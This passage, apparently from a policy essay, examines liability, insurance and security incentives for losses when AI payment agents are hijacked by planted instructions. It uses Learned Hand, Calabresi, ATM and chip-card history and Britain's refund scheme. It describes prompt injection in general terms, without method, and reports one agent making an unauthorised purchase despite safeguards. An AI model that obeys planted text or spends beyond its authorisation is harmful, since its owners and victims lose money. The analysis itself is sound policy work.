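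The smaller cover may not pay out at all if it applies only when an employee is deceived. Some policies also require someone to confirm new bank details by phone, so a business that lets its agent skip the call could lose cover for that reason alone.

### AI exclusions and policies for agents

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from Verisk, which in January 2026 introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, as well as for claims such as defamation. It defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, which includes an agent built on a language model. If the medication assistant's developer had this exclusion, its general liability insurer would probably refuse to pay for the patient's bleed, and the developer would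 need cover under a technology or professional policy.

The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, excluding claims based on almost any use of AI. These exclusions apply only where an insurer adds them, so a deployer has to check whether its own policy contains one. They also matter to victims, because a judgment against a small software company may be worth little if its insurance doesn't cover the claim.

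Other insurers have started to cover AI explicitly. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that treats a security failure caused by AI as an insured event, which could cover a hijacked agent. It also extended its cover for stolen payments to include thefts in which criminals send false instructions using deepfakes or other AI. This extension is less helpful in the invoice case, because the thief may not have used AI.

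Armilla, which arranges AI insurance with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays when a model performs worse than expected. A theft through prompt injection might not meet that test. If the insurer already knew that the agent obeyed one planted instruction in 500, and that rate hasn't changed, the theft doesn't show that the agent's performance has fallen. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure agents, combines insurance with audits that include tests against hostile inputs. A buyer would still need to check whether the policy covers the buyer's own stolen money or only claims by other people.

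Insurance also doesn't remove the liability limits in a developer's terms. An insurer that pays a claim can usually sue in the policyholder's place, but it gets no better rights than the policyholder had. If it reimburses the business for the $40,000 payment and then sues the developer, the same $360 cap will apply.

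## How does each allocation change spending on security?

The rules on who pays for hijacked payments also affect how many occur, because a company rarely spends more on preventing a loss than it expects the loss to cost it. In a simple economic model, the law should place each loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. For injected instructions, that will often be the developer, whose terms push most of the loss onto customers. Evidence from earlier payment fraud only partly supports the model. Banks and shops responded to changes in who had to pay, but some of their spending helped them win disputes rather than prevent fraud, and some fraud may have moved to payments the rules didn't cover.

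### The economic model

A business could prevent nearly every hijacked payment by having a person check each one by phone, but the checks would cost far more than the thefts. The model therefore looks for the lowest total cost:

total cost = precautions by the developer, the bank and the customer + (number of payments × probability of a hijack × loss per hijack)

Each extra precaution lowers the probability, though usually by less than the one before. The total is lowest when nobody could spend another dollar and prevent more than a dollar of expected loss. (The model counts stolen money as lost, although the thief still has it.)

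Judge Learned Hand turned a similar idea into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Since few precautions prevent all of the harm, it is more useful to compare a precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent.

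In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a court or legislature needn't work out the right precautions if it can identify the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the loss at the lowest cost. It can put the loss on that party and let it decide what to spend. Liability has to fall on a person or company because an AI agent has no money to lose. Kolt argues that incentives and monitoring, the usual ways of controlling human agents, might not work on software that very quickly makes decisions nobody can interpret.

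### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent makes 1,000,000 payments a year after reading text that a thief could have planted. Thieves hijack 1 in 10,000 of those payments, or 100 a year, and each hijack costs $2,000, so the yearly loss is $200,000. For $120,000 a year, the developer could redesign the agent and cut the rate to 1 in 100,000, which would leave ten hijacks and a loss of $20,000. Banks could achieve the same reduction for $400,000, perhaps because they can't see what the agent has read.

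The redesign costs $120,000, and the banks' precautions would cost $400,000. Either would prevent the same $180,000 of theft, so only the redesign is worthwhile. The table shows what each party would do if it looked only at its own costs.

| Who is liable | Does the developer redesign? | Hijacks a year | Developer pays | Banks pay | Customers pay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, strictly | Yes | 10 | $140,000 | Nothing | Nothing | $140,000 |
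| Developer, if negligent | Yes | 10 | $120,000 | Nothing | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Banks, strictly | No | 100 | Nothing | $200,000 | Nothing | $200,000 |
| Banks, if negligent | No | 100 | Nothing | Nothing | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Customers | No | 100 | Nothing | Nothing | $200,000 | $200,000 |

A strictly liable developer would pay victims $200,000 without a redesign, or $140,000 in total for the redesign and the ten hijacks that still occur, so it redesigns. It also redesigns under negligence, because otherwise it would owe at least $180,000 for the 90 hijacks the redesign would have prevented. But having redesigned, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining ten hijacks, so customers bear that $20,000 loss.

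Strictly liable banks would refund $200,000 rather than spend $400,000 on security. A court using the Hand formula wouldn't find that choice negligent, so under a negligence rule customers would bear the whole loss.

Bargaining could improve on the last three rows. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that it wouldn't matter whom the law made liable if everyone could negotiate freely. Strictly liable banks could offer the developer $150,000 for the redesign, and both sides would gain. A few large banks might manage this by admitting only agents that meet their security terms.

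Customers can't easily negotiate, but if they knew which agent was safer, they could pay 12 cents more per payment for it and save 18 cents. Ross Anderson's *Security Economics* (2012) compares security products to used cars, which sell at a discount because buyers can't tell good ones from bad. A developer that spends $120,000 on security customers can't see may lose business to a cheaper rival.

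The least-cost avoider also depends on what each party's precautions cost, so it is not the same party for every hijacked agent. If banks could stop the same thefts for $100,000 by holding first payments to new accounts, they would be the least-cost avoiders. In the invoice case, the least-cost avoider may be the owner, who could have kept a list of approved payees.

### What happens to the remaining hijacks

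In the example, strict liability and negligence lead to the same redesign, but people may use the agent more under negligence. The developer has to recover 12 cents per payment for the redesign under either rule, and another 2 cents for the remaining thefts under strict liability. Under negligence, customers who know about that 2 cents of risk will allow for it themselves. If they don't know, or if the victims are other people, such as the clinic's patients, the agent looks cheaper than it is and people use it too much. The economist Steven Shavell described this difference between the two rules in 1980.

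Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for better defences, which matters because prompt injection remains unsolved. Under negligence, a claimant has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, so a developer that has adopted every known precaution gains little from inventing another. A strictly liable developer still loses $20,000 a year after the redesign and would pay up to that much each year to stop the last ten hijacks.

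Customers with a guaranteed refund have less reason to limit what their agents can do. The usual legal solution is to reduce a careless customer's award, but that requires investigating each case.

### Cash machines in Britain and America

*Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson's 1993 survey, describes how American and British banks handled disputed cash withdrawals in the early 1990s. American banks had to refund the customer unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks insisted that their systems were never at fault, and told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

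A year later, Anderson reported in *Liability and Computer Security* that American banks spent less on security than British banks. The simple model predicts the opposite, because American banks bore the losses. British banks protected PINs with special hardware, while most American banks only encrypted them in software. Anderson thought British banks bought the hardware for "due diligence rather than security", so that they could point to it when a customer disputed a withdrawal. American banks could gain from it only if it reduced fraud, and most didn't think it was worth the price.

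*Information Security Economics* adds that British banks suffered more fraud even though they spent more. The economist Hal Varian suggested to Anderson that the cause was moral hazard, the carelessness of people who don't bear the consequences. Anderson's survey describes how it could have happened. Branch staff turned complaining customers away, so dishonest employees knew they were unlikely to get caught. And because the banks kept no central record of complaints, they couldn't see patterns in the fraud. In June 1992, a British minister said that errors affected at most 1 in 1.5 million withdrawals. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, that figure rose in stages to 1 in 34,000.

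British bankers also predicted that automatic refunds would lead to very many false claims. In America, such claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. This somewhat eases the worry that customers will blame their AI agents for purchases they regret, although a false claim about an agent may be harder to detect.

This evidence has serious limits. It comes from interviews with former bank employees and criminals, victims' statements and published material, not from matched fraud figures for the two countries. Anderson was also advising the customers who were suing the British banks. A bank can also buy less of one device without spending less on security overall, and Anderson's 1993 survey credits the American refund rule with encouraging encryption and cameras. The comparison still gives a good reason to ask what a bank's security spending is for, especially now that several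 American banks' terms make customers responsible for what their AI agents do.

### Chip cards in 2015

Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card bore the loss when a thief used a counterfeit of it in an American shop. The card networks then moved that loss to the shop if the card had a chip and the shop hadn't installed a chip reader. The issuer still paid if both the issuer and the shop had adopted chips, or if neither had.

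Equipment changed greatly after the new rule. Chip payments rose from less than 5% of in-person credit and debit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to the Kansas City Fed, part of America's central bank.

The effect on fraud was much weaker. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, counterfeit debit cards cost 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015, 6.6 cents in 2017 and 9.1 cents in 2021. On networks that developed from cash machines and traditionally use a PIN, the cost rose from 3.2 to 4.4 cents and then fell to 1.7 cents. In Australia and France, the cost was about 0.1 cents.

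Several things besides the liability rule affected these figures. American cards kept their magnetic stripes, so thieves could copy a stripe onto a fake card and damage its chip to make the card reader use the stripe instead. Fuel stations had about five more years to install chip readers. Many cards didn't need a PIN, which helps explain why losses from lost and stolen cards nearly tripled on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks. Nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without the rule, because there was no comparable group of shops outside it.

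Mastercard reported that counterfeit fraud costs fell by 54% in a year at retailers that had adopted chips or nearly had, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016). That figure leaves out shops without chip readers, where thieves could still use cards with copied magnetic stripes.

Thieves may also have moved online. The Federal Reserve (2018) found that the overall rate of card fraud hardly changed between 2015 and 2016. Its figures show that in-person fraud fell from 12.17 to 9.34 cents per $100, while remote fraud rose from 15.45 to 18.71. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025), a longer study of debit cards, found that online fraud began rising gradually before 2015 and did not surge afterwards. One possible reason for the lack of a surge is that stealing in shops was still fairly easy.

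Shops met the exact condition in the rule by installing card readers, but they had no control over magnetic stripes or PINs. Similarly, if a law protected developers whose agents asked for approval before paying, nearly every agent would probably ask, whether or not the question helped anyone notice a theft.

### Britain's refund scheme

The best evidence comes from Britain's APP scheme, which has split refunds between the sending and receiving firms since October 2024. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which compares April to December 2023 with the scheme's first year, using data from firms that handle 95% of the payments. To make the periods comparable, it allows for a summer peak in fraud and counts only scams that victims reported within six months.

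Losses were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower after the scheme began. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on detecting and preventing fraud. Their total refunds didn't change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. The scheme therefore seems to have had a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If slowly reported scams fell as much as the others, the benefit would be £18 million larger. But scams that sent money abroad, which the scheme doesn't cover, grew by £39 million a year. If the scheme caused all of that increase, the result would range from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. These figures also leave out the inconvenience of delayed payments and the distress that victims were spared.

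The scheme applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no control group and instead looked at which firms changed most. The five that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, but interviews support a link to the scheme. One firm that hadn't belonged to the earlier voluntary refund code said the new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment".

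Receiving firms generally paid nothing before the scheme. After it started, many began looking harder for accounts that thieves use to collect money. This should also help victims of hijacked agents, because a thief needs an account to receive the money whether he has fooled a person or an agent.

Refunds showed no sign of making customers careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the scheme's first 18 months, according to the PSR (2026). But only 24% of consumers surveyed in January 2025 knew about the scheme, and people are unlikely to take less care because of refunds they haven't heard of. Customers who set up a payment agent may read the refund rules more closely.

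The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the scheme for December 2026. That would be a good opportunity to settle whether deceiving a customer's software counts as deceiving the customer.

### When liability produces the wrong precautions

A bank that must refund hijacked payments can avoid the cost by blocking agents, as several American banks began to do in 2026. In the worked example, expected refunds come to 20 cents per payment, so a bank that earns only 5 cents from each payment will block them all. But if each payment saves the customer a dollar's worth of time, blocking a million payments gives up $1,000,000 of benefit to prevent $200,000 of theft. The bank could charge a 20-cent fee instead, though it might prefer to keep out a product that competes with its own assistant.

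A developer can use approval clicks to protect itself from liability. Anderson describes software firms that made clients sign off every small change to a specification, mainly to make it harder for the clients to sue. Asking users "Approve this payment?" a million times a year could have the same effect. If each click takes five seconds, users spend about 1,389 hours on them, worth roughly $28,000 at $20 an hour. If tired users catch only 10 of the 100 hijacks, the clicks prevent just $20,000 of theft. But if a court treats a click as consent, the clicks also shift the other $180,000 in losses to customers. Courts could discourage this by asking how often real users notice a false payment on that screen.

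Liability has little effect on a developer that couldn't pay the damages. The problem is worst when a single flaw exposes every customer at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that thieves find a piece of text that hijacks 100,000 customers' agents, and use it to steal $2,000 from each customer. The total loss would be $200 million, so the expected loss is $2 million a year. A developer with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year. It wouldn't spend $120,000 a year to prevent this theft, even though doing so would save other people almost $2 million a year on average.

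Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that might have to pay a large claim would check the developer's security before selling a policy. But insurers rely on most customers not claiming in the same year. According to Anderson's history of the field, researchers asked in 2005 why cyber insurance had grown so slowly, and one suggested answer was that a single attack could hit everyone who used the same software. Insurers face the same problem with businesses that all rely on a few AI models.

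Some victims will never discover what went wrong. Anderson describes thefts around the University of Trondheim in Norway, where a thief took 18,000 kroner with a stolen card whose limits should have stopped him at 11,000. The victim couldn't tell whether the part of the bank's system that had failed was the card, the reader, the network or something else. The bank refunded the extra 7,000 kroner without explanation and refused the rest. A customer whose agent has paid a thief may likewise be unable to tell whether the model, the settings or the bank was at fault. Yao warns that without a way to divide fault, either victims go uncompensated or developers face claims they can't predict.

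A developer has less reason to spend on security when some victims don't claim their losses. The redesign in the worked example costs $120,000 and prevents $180,000 of theft, so the developer will pay for it only if it expects to bear at least two-thirds of the losses. Frontier Economics cites survey evidence that only half of APP scam victims ask for a refund. If only half of the agent's victims claimed, the redesign would save the developer $90,000, so the developer wouldn't pay for it. The developer could also reject the redesign if juries put more than a third of the blame on the thief and it had to pay only its own share.

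### Proposed reforms

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three approaches to harm by AI agents: ordinary liability (the stick), immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices (the carrot), and compensation without proof of fault (the net). Sharing liability between companies is a fourth possibility.

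**Developer liability.** Legislators could make developers strictly liable for hijacked payments, including purely financial losses. This gives the best result in the worked example, and victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, which might be hard when the developer had taken precautions. Haykel describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against such purchases. The main objection is that the developer doesn't control how people use its agent. An owner who connects it to the company's main account with no payee list creates much of the risk, and careful customers would pay higher prices to cover that owner's losses. The law could reduce the owner's compensation, but the developer would then dispute the owner's settings in every case.

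**Safe harbours for audited security.** A developer that passes an independent audit would get immunity, or at least a presumption that it took care. If the audit required the redesign, the developer in the example would spend $120,000 to escape $200,000 of liability. But an audit certifies only what the auditor tested, and attackers will try something else. In one of the British cash-machine cases, a bank had a customer, a policeman, prosecuted for disputing six withdrawals. The bank's system included a product with an official security rating, but the rating had nothing to do with the dispute, and the bank didn't know about it. A safe harbour for AI agents would have to expire quickly and require tests by attackers who adapt. Even then, customers would bear the remaining losses, and the developer would have little reason to do better than the audit required.

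**Shared liability.** Each company that could have prevented a theft would pay part of the loss, which can leave them all with too little reason to act. If the developer and the banks each paid half, the redesign would save the developer only $90,000, so it wouldn't spend the $120,000 required. The banks wouldn't spend $400,000 to save $90,000 either. Britain's equal split still seems to have worked, probably because receiving firms went from paying nothing to paying half, and some cheap precautions were worth taking even for half the benefit. Singapore's scheme avoids the problem by placing the whole loss on one party.

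A bank could also refund the customer at once and then recover the full amount from the developer. The customer wouldn't have to trace the cause, and the developer would have a reason to redesign the agent. But the bank would need the agent's logs to prove its claim, and would bear the loss if the developer couldn't pay.

Online platforms and phone companies could contribute too. Frontier Economics cites figures showing that 69% of APP scams start on online platforms, and the PSR has said that technology and telecoms firms must play their part. Responsibility for injected instructions is harder to assign this way, because the planted text may arrive in an ordinary email that no host had reason to suspect.

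**No-fault funds.** A levy on agent payments could finance a fund that compensates victims quickly, whoever was to blame. At the original rate of hijacking, the levy would be 20 cents per payment. But a flat levy gives developers almost no reason to improve security. If ten developers of equal size pay into the fund and one spends $120,000 on the redesign, the fund saves $180,000, but that developer's share of the saving is only $18,000.

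The fund could charge more to developers whose agents cause more losses, as American workers' compensation insurance generally does to employers with worse injury records. It would then have to find out which agent caused each loss, but if the law gave it access to the logs, it could do that more easily than a victim could. A fund would be most useful after an attack that hit thousands of customers at once, because the developer probably couldn't pay them all under any liability rule.
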